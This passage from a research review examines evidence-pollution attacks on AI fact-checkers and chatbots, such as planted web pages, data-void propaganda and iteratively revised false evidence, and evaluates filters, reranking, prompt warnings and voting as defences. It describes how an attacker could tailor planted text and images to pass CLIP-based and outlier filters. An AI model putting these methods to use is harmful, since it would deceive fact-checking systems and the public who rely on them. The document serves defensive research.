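Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates than NewsGuard. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they collected 416 answers to 13 prompts from ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They acknowledge that their own study is small, and its 13 prompts cover only a few distinct claims.

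All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to the ten prompts about narrow details that other outlets had barely covered. They made up about 11% of the answers to those prompts. No answer to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little.

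Their evidence explains when the pages reach a chatbot better than why the pages exist. If propaganda had entered the models' training on a large scale, one would expect its claims to appear in answers to broad questions too. An attacker who relies on search would succeed first on narrow topics, which is where Alyukov and colleagues found the citations. The two explanations can therefore both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. Lawfare similarly distinguishes false stories that end up in search results after many sites repeat them from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

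An attack can fail even when an answer cites the planted source. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

These audits document propaganda reaching chatbots through the open web, which the tests on closed collections cannot do. They don't document an attacker changing an image-caption checker's verdict by planting pages for one photograph. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that research on language models as the targets of such attacks is limited but growing.

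In a data void, the third hurdle largely disappears because the search finds little genuine evidence to oppose a planted page. News photographs may often have this problem, given how little text the searches found for VERITE. A claim about a local event or a little-known person could have no genuine text at all when a false caption first appears, and a single planted page might then be the only account the checker reads.

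## Filtering and reranking evidence before the model reads it

A fact-checker can remove suspect evidence, or rank it lower, before its model reads it. It can filter items by source, by date, by whether a machine wrote them, or by how well they fit the claim. None of these criteria measures truth, so every filter lets some false items through and discards some good ones. Losing a good item matters most in a data void, where the search may have found only one honest account.

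Yan and colleagues tried three filters on the polluted evidence from their main test. The first keeps only evidence from popular websites, the second uses a classifier trained to recognise generated items, and the third reranks the evidence by comparing text with images. The table gives accuracy.

| | Clean evidence | Polluted, no filter | Popular websites only | Trained classifier | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
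| SNIFFER, NewsCLIPpings | 88.85% | 76.42% | 73.71% | 79.00% | 87.68% |
| SNIFFER, VERITE | 73.69% | 59.41% | 60.18% | 68.99% | 71.78% |
| GPT-4o, NewsCLIPpings | 87.27% | 77.72% | 76.90% | 81.69% | 87.07% |
| GPT-4o, VERITE | 77.53% | 64.29% | 64.56% | 72.13% | 73.17% |

### Lists of trusted and distrusted websites

Filtering evidence by website popularity lowered SNIFFER's accuracy on NewsCLIPpings by 2.71 points, or about 200 more wrong verdicts than with no filter. The filter kept only pages from the top million websites in Tranco, a public ranking of popular sites. That list includes social media and forums, where anyone can publish, and leaves out many small local news outlets. SNIFFER's F1 fell by 5.2 points for fake pairs but barely changed for real pairs. This would be expected if the filter discarded honest reports that exposed a mismatch between image and caption and kept planted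 text that hid it.

The size of the loss depends on which websites the generated items appeared to come from. Nobody had published these items, and Yan and colleagues don't explain how they assigned them to websites. If they had assigned every generated item to an obscure site, the same filter would have looked excellent.

In their tests on posts from X, Xiao and colleagues filtered by reputation instead, removing search results from websites they considered untrustworthy. With text found through the caption, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.3%, a gain of about three posts out of 240. The gain was about five posts with images found through the caption and four with text found through the image. Each change is small enough to be chance, though all three are improvements. In one case, the caption described the news as an unconfirmed rumour, but GPT-4o still accepted it because an unreliable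 page supported it. With that page removed, GPT-4o rejected the post.

These search results contained no planted evidence. The benchmark also suits this kind of filter because its real posts come from four large news organisations, whose stories other well-known outlets usually cover too. A true post about a village council would have less coverage from reputable outlets.

Such lists can leave many pages unrated. Papadopoulos and colleagues retrieved 44,559 pages for the posts in the X-POSE dataset and removed 6,366 social media items. They then looked up the remaining websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy, and removed 1,404 articles from outlets with low credibility. Of the 36,789 pages left, 18,536 had no rating. Dropping these unrated pages would discard half the remaining evidence, including pages from honest outlets too small to have a rating, but keeping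 them would also let in any site an attacker had recently registered.

Banning social media can also remove useful evidence, because the original source of a photograph is often someone's post. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which the search traced a misused picture to a Facebook user, which exposed the false caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a separate reason for the ban, which was to keep the Community Notes that supplied their labels out of the evidence. Their detector, TRENT, lost 1.8 points without the filter, or roughly ten posts in the test set.

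Evidence can also be filtered by date. About half the articles in X-POSE appeared after the post they were meant to check. When Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed only earlier articles, TRENT's macro-F1 fell by 0.9 points, and nine general-purpose VLMs lost between 0 and about 3 points. They wanted to simulate checking a new claim, but the same rule would also block any page planted after a post began to circulate. It would not stop an attacker who publishes supporting pages before their own post or backdates a page, and it would discard later reports that debunk the post.

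### Detecting machine-written evidence

The trained classifier improved SNIFFER's score by 2.6 points on NewsCLIPpings and 9.6 on VERITE. Yan and colleagues trained it on 10,000 items from their own polluted collection, so it had seen output from GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion, the same two generators that produced the false evidence in the test. These gains are probably close to the best case, because a real attacker might use a different generator. Yan and colleagues also tested the open model Vicuna-13B without such training on 10,000 texts, half of them machine-written, and report an accuracy of only 41.3% in identifying the machine-written ones.

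In *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers recognise machine-written comments of a kind they weren't trained on. The study is text-only, and its "evidence" consists of users' comments, which help detectors recognise fake news, rumours, hate speech and sarcasm. They used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to rewrite genuine comments in some tests and invent new ones in others. A classifier trained on the same kind of comment it was tested on reached an F1 of at least 96%. A classifier trained on invented comments and tested on rewritten ones had an average score of 68.35.

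Two detectors that need no training, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, also struggled. They judge a text by the probability a language model assigns to its wording. Given one machine-written comment and one human comment, Fast-DetectGPT would rate the machine-written one as more suspicious about 74% of the time and Binoculars about 80%, while guessing would get 50%. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the comments being short. Page titles and picture captions, the usual text evidence for an image-caption checker, are just as short.

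Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be poor at identifying false claims. GPT-4, for example, correctly called BBC3 a British television channel in the same text that misdescribed its programmes. People also write false captions without AI, and the Pravda sites mostly copy what others have written. Machine-written text is also becoming common. Yan and colleagues cite research in which its share on sites such as Quora and Medium rose from 2% to nearly 40% in two years.

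Suppose a search returns 1,000 pages, 300 written by machines and 700 by people. If 10% of the machine-written pages and 5% of the human ones are false, a perfect detector of machine-written text removes 30 false pages and 270 accurate ones, and leaves 35 false pages. These numbers are invented, but the detector will remove more accurate pages than false ones whenever most machine-written pages are accurate.

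Machine-written text can reduce a detector's accuracy even when it contains nothing false. One method in the study by Wan and colleagues only rephrased genuine comments. Five detectors trained on human comments lost between 2% and 7% of their accuracy on the rephrased versions, while two language models that received only a prompt lost none. The trained detectors apparently did worse because the style was unfamiliar. Retraining them on a mixture of human and machine text might solve that problem without discarding any evidence.

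The same five detectors lost between 1% and 5% of their accuracy when Wan and colleagues removed half the comments at random. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a detector loses when a filter removes too much evidence.

### Scoring evidence by relevance

Many fact-checkers filter evidence by relevance, mainly to cope with noise. In LEMMA, by Xuan and colleagues, GPT-4V rates how closely each search result's topic matches the post and drops the weak matches. It then searches the remaining pages for passages that support or refute the post and copies them with the page's title and date.

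Neither step checks whether a passage is true or whether its publisher is reliable. A planted passage that states the caption as fact is on topic and clearly supports the post, so it should pass both easily. This may partly explain LEMMA's large drop on DriftBench. It is also unclear whether the filter helps with ordinary evidence. Xuan and colleagues report a version of LEMMA that was 3.6 to 4.3 points less accurate, but they describe it as lacking image search in the table and as lacking the filter in the table's caption.

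Xiao and colleagues adapted the second step for their tests on X. GPT-4o first picked out the parts of each search result that were highly relevant to the post, then judged the post from those parts. With text found through the image, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.3%, which is about eight more posts judged correctly. With text or images found through the caption, the gain was about one post. Filtering may help more with text found through the image because that text covers whatever the page around the picture discusses, much of which has nothing to do with the caption. The extra step greatly increases the amount of text the model must process.

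Shortening the evidence can make a model more confident without giving it better grounds. One caption about an attack in New Orleans said the city had removed security barriers for repairs beforehand. Given the full evidence, GPT-4o objected that nothing mentioned the removal of barriers. It accepted the caption when given only the extracted passages, because they discussed plans for permanent barriers. Xiao and colleagues present this as a success, but the passages described in the model's answer don't show that anyone had removed the barriers.

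CMIE, by Li and colleagues, keeps all its evidence and scores each item. GPT-4o explains why the picture and caption might belong together, divides that explanation into topics, and rates each page title from 0 to 10 for relevance to those topics. The model then receives all the titles, with their scores and the reasons for them, to reach a verdict, so a low-scoring title can still have some influence.

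In one example, a caption about a Bristol school that wants to keep playground games alive was paired with a photograph of children with flags and a baton. GPT-4o initially scored the match 8 out of 10. But the titles of pages that carried the photograph were about the 2014 Commonwealth Games in Glasgow and the baton relay before them. CMIE concluded that the photograph came from the relay and rejected the pair, whereas LEMMA found pages confirming that the school existed and accepted the pair.

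On NewsCLIPpings with ordinary evidence, GPT-4o scored 85% with the titles alone, 87% with the explanation added, and 90% with the scores added as well. The first step often goes wrong because a well-chosen false pair looks plausible. GPT-4o rated 1,278 false pairs as strongly connected, about 35% of all false pairs in the test set, but CMIE still caught 70% of those 1,278.

A planted title that repeats the caption would probably get a high score too, since the explanation is partly built from the caption. Yet CMIE lost 5.6 points on DriftBench, far less than LEMMA did. This may be because CMIE never deletes the genuine titles, so they can still contradict the planted one.

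Hua, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Checking Fact with Better Retrieval*, argue that general-purpose search models often return evidence that is similar to a claim but not relevant to it. Their method turns claims and evidence into text, describes them in terms of events, then retrieves and reranks candidates. Matching events should filter out a report on last year's debate when the claim is about this year's. It offers less protection against a planted page, because an attacker will describe the event in the claim.

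### Ranking text by the photograph and pictures by the caption

An attacker who writes false text usually starts from the caption, so a filter that favours text close to the caption favours the attacker. Yan and colleagues instead rank text by how well it fits the photograph, and pictures by how well they fit the caption. They use CLIP, which turns any image or text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images and texts that belong together. If $f$ is this conversion, $I$ the claim's photograph and $T_j$ a piece of retrieved text, the text's score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

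$$s(T_j) = \frac{f(I)\cdot f(T_j)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert f(T_j)\rVert}.$$

The score of a retrieved picture $V_j$ is likewise the cosine similarity between $f(T)$ and $f(V_j)$, where $T$ is the caption. The detector, which needs no retraining, then reads only the highest-scoring text and the five highest-scoring pictures.

This invented example uses two numbers per item instead of CLIP's several hundred. The first stands roughly for "tennis" and the second for "politics". The photograph of Tim Henman is (0.8, 0.6), because a man in a suit looks somewhat political, and the caption about Nick Clegg is (0.28, 0.96). The search found a headline about a tennis player's funeral at (0.96, 0.28), and an attacker planted a sentence about Clegg at (0, 1). Each pair of numbers has length 1, so the cosine between two items is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.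 For the headline and the photograph, it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94.

| Text | Similarity to the photograph | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Headline about the funeral | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Planted sentence about Clegg | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Ranking the evidence by the photograph puts the headline first, while ranking it by the caption puts the planted sentence first. In the real case, a line naming Henman among the mourners ranked first, and SNIFFER correctly rejected the caption.

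On the NewsCLIPpings test set, this reranking raised SNIFFER's accuracy from 76.42% to 87.68%, close to its 88.85% with clean evidence. Ranking text against the caption and pictures against the photograph raised it to only 80.34%. The next table shows how often the top-ranked item came from the real search.

| Evidence | Ranked by | Top item is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the photograph | 72.78% |
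| Text | the caption | 61.47% |
| Pictures | the caption | 76.38% |
| Pictures | the photograph | 64.03% |

About 48% of the texts and 50% of the pictures in the collection were clean, so all four rankings did better than picking at random.

The way Yan and colleagues made the false evidence may explain why ranking across media works better, though they don't test this. GPT-4 wrote the false text from the caption. If the caption belongs to another event, that text should fit the photograph poorly, while text from pages that carry the photograph should fit it well. The generated pictures are variations on the claim's photograph, so they should fit a wrong caption about as badly as the photograph does.

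Two of the study's results complicate this. When text was scored against the photograph in a sample of 500 claims, the differences between polluted and clean scores were centred on zero. They should have been centred below zero if false text usually fitted the photograph worse. Ranking text against the caption should also have favoured the polluted text, which was written from the caption, but the top item was clean more often than chance. Real pairs may explain both results, since their false text describes the right event and the search often finds the original caption almost word for word. Separate figures for real and fake pairs would test this explanation.

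Some of the gain may also come from giving SNIFFER less evidence to read. It received all the polluted evidence before reranking, but only one text and five pictures afterwards. A run with one text and five pictures chosen at random would separate the two effects, but Yan and colleagues don't report one. They also don't rerank clean evidence, so it is unclear how much the method reduces accuracy in that case.

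For SNIFFER, discarding all the web text might have worked about as well as reranking it. Qi and colleagues measured 88.2% for a version that received the names Google attaches to the image but no web text. That result also makes it less surprising that SNIFFER did so well when 27% of its top texts were still polluted. GPT-4o probably did benefit from the reranked evidence, since its 87.07% is higher than the 83% Li and colleagues found with internal knowledge alone, although the prompts differed.

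On VERITE, pollution caused opposite errors in CCN and GPT-4o, and reranking corrected both. This finding relies on approximate recall figures derived from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Evidence | CCN, real | CCN, fake | GPT-4o, real | GPT-4o, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81% | 53% | 73% | 83% |
| Polluted | 95% | 16% | 45% | 84% |
| Polluted, then reranked | 70% | 53% | 68% | 78% |

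With reranking, CCN again caught as many fakes as it did with clean evidence, but it rejected more real pairs. GPT-4o regained most of its recall on real pairs and lost a little on fakes. Reranking may have caused some of the remaining loss in both detectors by discarding good evidence.

Keeping fewer items removes more polluted evidence but also discards clean evidence. As the list grew from one item to ten, the clean share fell from 72.78% to 57.89% for texts and from 76.38% to 56.73% for pictures. But a NewsCLIPpings claim has about eight clean texts on average, so keeping only one text discards at least seven of them. TRENT, which ranks each kind of evidence against the part of the claim used to search for it, kept improving until it read ten items from each search, though its evidence contained no planted falsehoods. Turning off the ranking lowered its score by 1.7 points, about as much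 as turning off the source filter.

### An attacker who writes to fit the photograph

The attacker in this test wrote the text without looking at the photograph. A real attacker would have good reason to look, because the checker's image search finds text only on pages that contain the picture. Anyone who publishes such a page has the photograph and could describe what it shows while giving the wrong names, place or date.

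CLIP scores how well a text matches a picture, based mostly on what is visible. A sentence about two men in suits talking outside a church, no matter whom it names, might match the Henman photograph as well as the BBC headline does. Reranking would then do little to favour the headline. CLIP may recognise some famous faces, which would help somewhat with a claim about Henman but hardly at all with a claim about a local official.

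An attacker can exploit the same weakness with pictures by choosing or generating ones that fit the caption, instead of varying the claim's photograph. Ha and colleagues' attack on question answering showed that pictures made to match a false text can rank highly. Because CLIP is public, an attacker can also check a planted item's score before publishing it.

Nobody seems to have tested cross-modal reranking against an attacker who has read about the defence. Yan and colleagues say they deliberately used simple prompts and leave more sophisticated attacks to future work. They also warn that the method may not suit changes that preserve the match between text and image, such as a small edit to a picture. The recovery to 87.68% therefore applies to careless pollution written from captions, and it probably overstates how well the method would work against an informed attacker.

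An attacker who adapts must write text that fits the photograph and still supports the caption. This is hard if the picture plainly shows something else, such as a tennis match, but easy if it is the usual close-up of a politician at a microphone. Software chose the false image-caption pairs in NewsCLIPpings to look plausible.

### Spotting planted sentences by comparing them with the rest

Qazi and colleagues proposed a filter for text-only fact-checking that compares retrieved sentences with each other instead of with the claim. The idea is that genuine sentences about a claim resemble one another, while planted ones must stay close to the claim but contradict the rest of the evidence.

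The filter, GLAD, starts with 20 retrieved sentences and passes on the ten least suspicious. It gives each sentence two scores. One comes from the average similarity in meaning between sentence $i$ and the other $k-1$ retrieved sentences, where $v_i$ is the list of numbers that the search model assigns to it:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

For the other score, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by the words they use, treats the largest group as genuine, and gives higher scores to sentences that are far from that group or belong to a small one. It then puts both scores on the same scale and averages them.

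Qazi and colleagues tested this on two collections of real-world claims, RAWFC (three labels) and LIAR-RAW (six labels), using two search models, Nomic and Qwen. The table gives the share of planted sentences that each filter removed. TrustRAG and RAGDefender are earlier defences.

| | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 85–86% | 70–72% |
| Similarity in meaning only | 74–78% | 57–58% |
| Vocabulary only | 17–18% | 25–27% |
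| TrustRAG | 68–72% | 54–55% |
| RAGDefender | 27–29% | 35–38% |

GLAD removed 70% of the planted sentences on LIAR-RAW, compared with the 50% expected from dropping ten of the 20 sentences at random. Filtering by the vocabulary score alone did much worse than chance and removed mostly genuine sentences. The planted sentences repeat the claim's key words, so they probably look more typical than much of the genuine evidence. Adding the vocabulary score to the other score still improved detection.

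Suppose that 7 of the 20 sentences are planted and GLAD removes five of them. It also drops five of the 13 genuine sentences, so the model reads eight genuine sentences and two planted ones, and the planted share falls from 35% to 20%. GLAD drops ten sentences even when none are planted, but on clean collections this changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between repeated runs.

On polluted LIAR-RAW, GLAD raised F1 from 0.140 to 0.236 with Nomic and from 0.133 to 0.239 with Qwen. F1 on clean data was 0.271 and 0.266, respectively, so GLAD recovered 73% and 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, pollution lowered F1 by only about 0.04, which is close to the variation between runs, so the recovery rates there mean little.

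The researchers polluted only the training collection, so these figures don't measure how many wrong verdicts GLAD would prevent if planted sentences appeared during a check. A single model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote all the planted text, which wasn't designed to get past the filter. Qazi and colleagues say the most pressing next step is to test GLAD against an attacker who knows about it.

The method also assumes that most sentences are genuine. In the strongest Fact2Fiction attack, planted text made up 95% of what DEFAME retrieved, so a filter like GLAD would treat the few genuine sentences as outliers. The same could happen in a data void, where an attacker needs only a few pages to outnumber the genuine ones.

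Before testing the filter, Qazi and colleagues measured how the damage changes with retrieval depth, the number of sentences the checker reads for each claim. These are the F1 scores for the search model Qwen without a filter.

| Sentences read | LIAR-RAW, clean | LIAR-RAW, polluted | Planted share | RAWFC, clean | RAWFC, polluted | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.270 | 0.205 | 17.4% | 0.519 | 0.440 | 8.1% |
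| 5 | 0.274 | 0.164 | 25.1% | 0.537 | 0.512 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.148 | 35.2% | 0.620 | 0.543 | 17.4% |

On LIAR-RAW, reading three sentences instead of ten would lower F1 by about 0.01 if the collection were clean and raise it by about 0.06 if it were polluted. By this measure, the shorter list is better if the chance of pollution is above roughly 15%, or about 37% with Nomic. The planted sentences were concentrated lower in the list, where they took about 43% of places four to ten. Genuine sentences that closely matched the claim ranked first, and the remaining genuine sentences were weaker matches, which were easier for planted text to outrank.

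On RAWFC, by contrast, the checker scored higher with ten sentences than with three, even when the collection was polluted. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Developers therefore have to test how many sentences work best for a fact-checker on its own kind of claims, with and without planted evidence.

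## Making the model weigh suspect evidence

Some planted evidence will get past any filter, so a fact-checker also needs ways to limit the harm that evidence does once the model reads it. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed two methods for text-only question answering: warning the model, and taking a vote over separate groups of evidence. Yan and colleagues adapted both for image-caption pairs and added a third, which checks one retrieved text against the photograph. The table gives accuracy on the evidence from their main pollution test.

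| | SNIFFER, NewsCLIPpings | GPT-4o, NewsCLIPpings | SNIFFER, VERITE | GPT-4o, VERITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean evidence, no defence | 88.85% | 87.27% | 73.69% | 77.53% |
| Polluted evidence, no defence | 76.42% | 77.72% | 59.41% | 64.29% |
| Warning in the prompt | 79.49% | 83.50% | 69.51% | 66.03% |
| Voting over groups | 68.51% | 72.33% | 64.81% | 64.98% |
| Checking a text against the photograph | 87.51% | 86.87% | 70.21% | 74.39% |
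| The same check plus reranking | 88.82% | 88.00% | 72.82% | 75.44% |

### Warnings in the prompt

The warning tells the model that some of the evidence may be there to mislead it and that it should check credibility before answering. On NewsCLIPpings, this recovered about a quarter of SNIFFER's lost accuracy and three-fifths of GPT-4o's. On VERITE, the order reversed, with SNIFFER recovering about 70% of its loss and GPT-4o only 13%. The results do not explain this reversal.

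On NewsCLIPpings, the warning seems to have mainly helped the detectors recognize real pairs, rather than making them reject more pairs of every kind. Judging by recall derived from the published accuracy and F1 scores, SNIFFER still caught about 72% of the fakes, while its recall of real pairs rose from 81% to 87%. GPT-4o's gain also came mostly from real pairs.

Both detectors had scored about 83% on NewsCLIPpings without web evidence, though in other studies with different prompts, so the warning seems at best to have restored the accuracy they would have had without a search. This is plausible, since knowing that some evidence may be false doesn't help a detector find which evidence is false.

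### Voting over groups of evidence

For the vote, Yan and colleagues divide the evidence at random into groups, get a verdict from each and take the majority, so that a planted item can spoil only one group's verdict. On NewsCLIPpings, voting lowered SNIFFER's accuracy by 7.9 points and GPT-4o's by 5.4, compared with no defence. SNIFFER became worse at recognising both real and fake pairs.

The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the number of polluted items is one likely cause. A vote strengthens whatever tendency the groups already have. With five independent groups, the majority is right 68% of the time if each group has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Generated items made up about half of the evidence in this test, so nearly every group would contain some. The groups also weren't independent, because all the false text for a claim came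 from the same caption and could cause the same error in several groups.

Splitting the evidence can also remove context needed for a verdict. In the Nick Clegg example, a group of only generated texts contains nothing that connects the photograph with Tim Henman or the funeral.

Wan and colleagues found signs of this second problem in their text-only study of detectors that read users' comments. They tested the same kind of vote, which they called a "mixture of experts", on four detectors and ten datasets. When they removed half the comments at random and added nothing false, voting improved performance in only one of the 40 combinations of detector and dataset. It lowered each detector's average performance, measured as a percentage of its original level, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

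Voting worked better when the researchers repeated one comment five times. It improved dEFEND, a fake-news detector from 2019, on eight of the ten datasets, probably because the copies could no longer dominate all the evidence at once. When a language model invented the comments, the average change per detector ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.8. The computation needed to check a post also rises in proportion to the number of groups.

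The VERITE results don't fit either explanation well. Each claim there has about two real texts and three generated ones on average, so voting should have done even more harm than on NewsCLIPpings. Instead, it raised SNIFFER's accuracy by 5.4 points. Recall of fakes rose from about 47% to 70%, while recall of real pairs fell from about 73% to 60%. Perhaps many groups held so little text that SNIFFER relied more on comparing the image with the caption. Running the same vote on clean evidence would show how much of the effect comes from splitting the evidence.

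### Checking a text against the photograph

Yan and colleagues' method, cross-modal claim-evidence reasoning, first uses CLIP to find the retrieved text closest to the caption. The detector then checks whether that text fits the photograph, just as it checks the caption. It combines this result with those of its other checks to reach a verdict.

The text closest to the caption may well be planted, since the attacker wrote it from the caption. The check can still work because it treats the text as a second caption to test rather than as a fact. In the Clegg example, the check selected a generated sentence about Clegg's support for the local candidate, which gave SNIFFER another chance to detect the mismatch. SNIFFER found that the sentence was about Clegg while the photograph showed Henman, and rejected the pair.

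This check raised SNIFFER's accuracy on polluted NewsCLIPpings evidence to 87.51%. Adding cross-modal reranking raised it to 88.82%, close to its score on clean evidence. Each defence recovered about 11 points alone, but the two recovered only 12.4 together, so their benefits overlap. Together they also raised RED-DOT from 73.75% to 84.69%, close to its clean score of 84.98%. CCN stayed further below its clean score, reaching 80.21% compared with 84.28%.

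The paper's discussion says SNIFFER reached 75.44% on VERITE with both defences, but according to its tables, GPT-4o reached that score and SNIFFER reached 72.82%.

The defences could still do some harm even if they bring a detector's score close to its clean one. With both defences, GPT-4o scored higher on polluted NewsCLIPpings evidence than it did on clean evidence without them. When the researchers also added the warning, SNIFFER's gain implies a score of about 89.9%, a point above its clean score. The defences therefore probably help with ordinary noise too, and detectors can score higher than they do on clean evidence without defences. A fair test would also run the defended detectors on clean evidence, but Yan and colleagues don't report those results.

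The check can also reach the right verdict for a weak reason. In the Republican debate example, the detector rejected the fake pair partly because the photograph showed more candidates than the four in the caption. Genuine news captions often leave out some of the people pictured, so the same reasoning could lead a detector to reject real pairs. On VERITE, however, SNIFFER's recall of real pairs rose from about 73% to 84% with both defences.

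### Deciding whether to use the evidence

A system can also discard suspect evidence and answer from internal knowledge instead. *Trust Before Fusion* tests this approach on QIMG-7, its July 2026 benchmark of 110 factual questions that require multi-sentence answers. The task is question answering, so the results don't include real-or-fake verdicts.

For each question, the model receives five text passages and one image. The text is clean or polluted, and the image is clean or polluted in one of seven ways, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 combinations and 1,760 test cases. The polluted image may have a false caption, come from another question, show an edited scene, or have a false statement printed across it. It may also have a small added patch designed to mislead image software, be blended with a second picture, or copy another picture's style. A language model polluted the text by rewriting each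 passage with at least two facts changed.

The source-aware method has the model write three answers: one from internal knowledge, one using the text, and one using both text and image. The model then reads these answers along with the text and the image's caption and source, but not the image itself. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious and recommends one of the answers. The system follows the recommendation only if the text is rated trustworthy, and otherwise gives the answer from internal knowledge.

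GPT-4o mini scored every answer by how well trusted evidence supported it. The table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the same model also wrote and selected the answers.

| Answer used | Clean text | Polluted text |
|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge only | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Text only | 92.0 | 43.0 |
| Text and image | 90.8 | 49.0 |
| The answer most similar to the other two | 90.8 | 48.1 |
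| Text if it looks trustworthy, otherwise internal knowledge | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Source-aware selection | 88.1 | 75.1 |

Compared with always using the text and image, source-aware selection gained 26.1 points on polluted text and lost 2.7 on clean text. By these figures, it is worth using if more than about 9% of questions come with polluted text. Choosing the answer most similar to the other two didn't help, probably because two of the three answers relied on the same polluted text and so tended to agree. Voting can fail for the same reason.

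With polluted text, the method used internal knowledge in 98.9% of cases, so its score was close to that of a model given no evidence. It detected bad text very well but didn't extract correct information from it. It also fell back on internal knowledge in 19.1% of cases with clean text, which accounts for much of the drop in its score there.

The false text may have been easy to recognise because the language model rewrote the passages one at a time, so they could contradict each other as well as the truth. For a question about the Palace of Versailles, the polluted text called it a military headquarters in Lyon. The system rejected this text because the passages disagreed about the palace's location and history. The system might have accepted five false passages that agreed with each other. All five passages also appear to have been false in the polluted condition, so the test doesn't show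 whether the method can handle a mixture of good and bad text.

With clean text, polluted images changed the average score of each method that used images by at most 2.6 points, presumably because the text was already enough to answer most questions. A method that judges only the text scored nearly as well as source-aware selection, at about a fifth of the cost. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how these methods would handle image-caption claims, where the photograph is part of what the system must judge.

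The method also depends on how well the model judges evidence. This table gives the change in score when each model used source-aware selection instead of always using the text and image.

| Model | Clean text | Polluted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −2.7 | +26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −1.9 | +20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −23.4 | +32.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +11.5 | −12.1 |

With the method, Qwen became so cautious that it lost nearly all the benefit of clean text. The method is worth using for Qwen only if more than about 42% of questions come with polluted text. Llama did worse on polluted text with the method than without it.

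Internal knowledge is a safe alternative only for subjects the model knows. Without evidence, GPT-4o mini scored about 96 on one set of broad factual questions but only about 63 on short biographies. One question asked for a biography of William Post, and false text in the image called him the inventor of the microwave oven. The system rejected that claim, but its answer from internal knowledge gave the wrong birth date. The scoring model missed the error and gave the answer full marks.

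In an image-caption checker, the equivalent would be to judge the picture and caption without search results. On NewsCLIPpings, that gives an accuracy of about 83%, well above the scores of undefended checkers given polluted evidence but below the scores with good evidence. This approach would probably do worse on recent or local news. For such claims, the model needs truthful evidence to weigh against the planted item, as GPT-5.4 had in *DRNOISE* when it received every record at once.

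### False evidence revised to look credible

In most pollution tests, a model writes the false evidence once. In a text-only study, *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write evidence for false claims and then, over several rounds, assess whether it looked authentic and rewrite it. Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or lower as a correct rejection.

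The 250 false claims came from existing misinformation datasets, and GPT-4.1 could identify all of them as false. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, rejected 96.0% of them with no evidence and 94.0% with the first drafts of the evidence. The rate fell to 63.6% after one revision, 58.8% after two, and 54.4% after five. Testing with only the first drafts would have shown almost no effect on GPT-5.

The researchers tested their defence on a different set, 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 had written from real news articles. A separate model, the analyst, reads the claim and its evidence and writes a warning about how the evidence might influence a reader. The warning goes in front of the evidence. One claim was that X-rays of a famous portrait showed Bonnie Prince Charlie dressed as a woman. The analyst wrote that the reference to X-ray analysis gave the story apparent scientific authority, and that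 no reputable source had reported such a finding.

The next table shows the share of false claims that GPT-5 rejected. The hard claims stay closest to the original news article.

| Evidence | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| False evidence after three revisions | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% |
| With warnings by Qwen2.5-72B | 74.6% | 51.3% | 40.5% |
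| With warnings by GPT-5 | 81.6% | 60.7% | 47.5% |
| With warnings by GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

On hard claims, the warnings recovered between 21% and 56% of the loss. GPT-4.1 was the best analyst, perhaps because it had written the evidence and could recognise its own patterns. A defender usually won't know which model an attacker used, so the results for the other two analysts are a better guide to performance in practice.

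Every claim in the study is false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. This is a serious problem for judging the defence, because the analyst's instructions call for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true. Accurate evidence for a true claim would also trigger a warning. The warnings might therefore make GPT-5 reject well-supported true claims, and the study can't show how often.

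With the same evidence, turning on Qwen-turbo's reasoning mode lowered the share of hard claims it rejected from 55.0% to 29.4%. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to favour a coherent story over its existing knowledge. Adding GPT-4.1's warnings raised the share to 73.7% with reasoning still on.

### Retraining on corrected mistakes

A detector can also learn from polluted evidence after it has made mistakes. In the study of users' comments, Wan and colleagues assumed that experts would correct some of a detector's wrong verdicts, and trained it further on those corrections. They call this "parameter updating" and describe it as the most effective of their defences.

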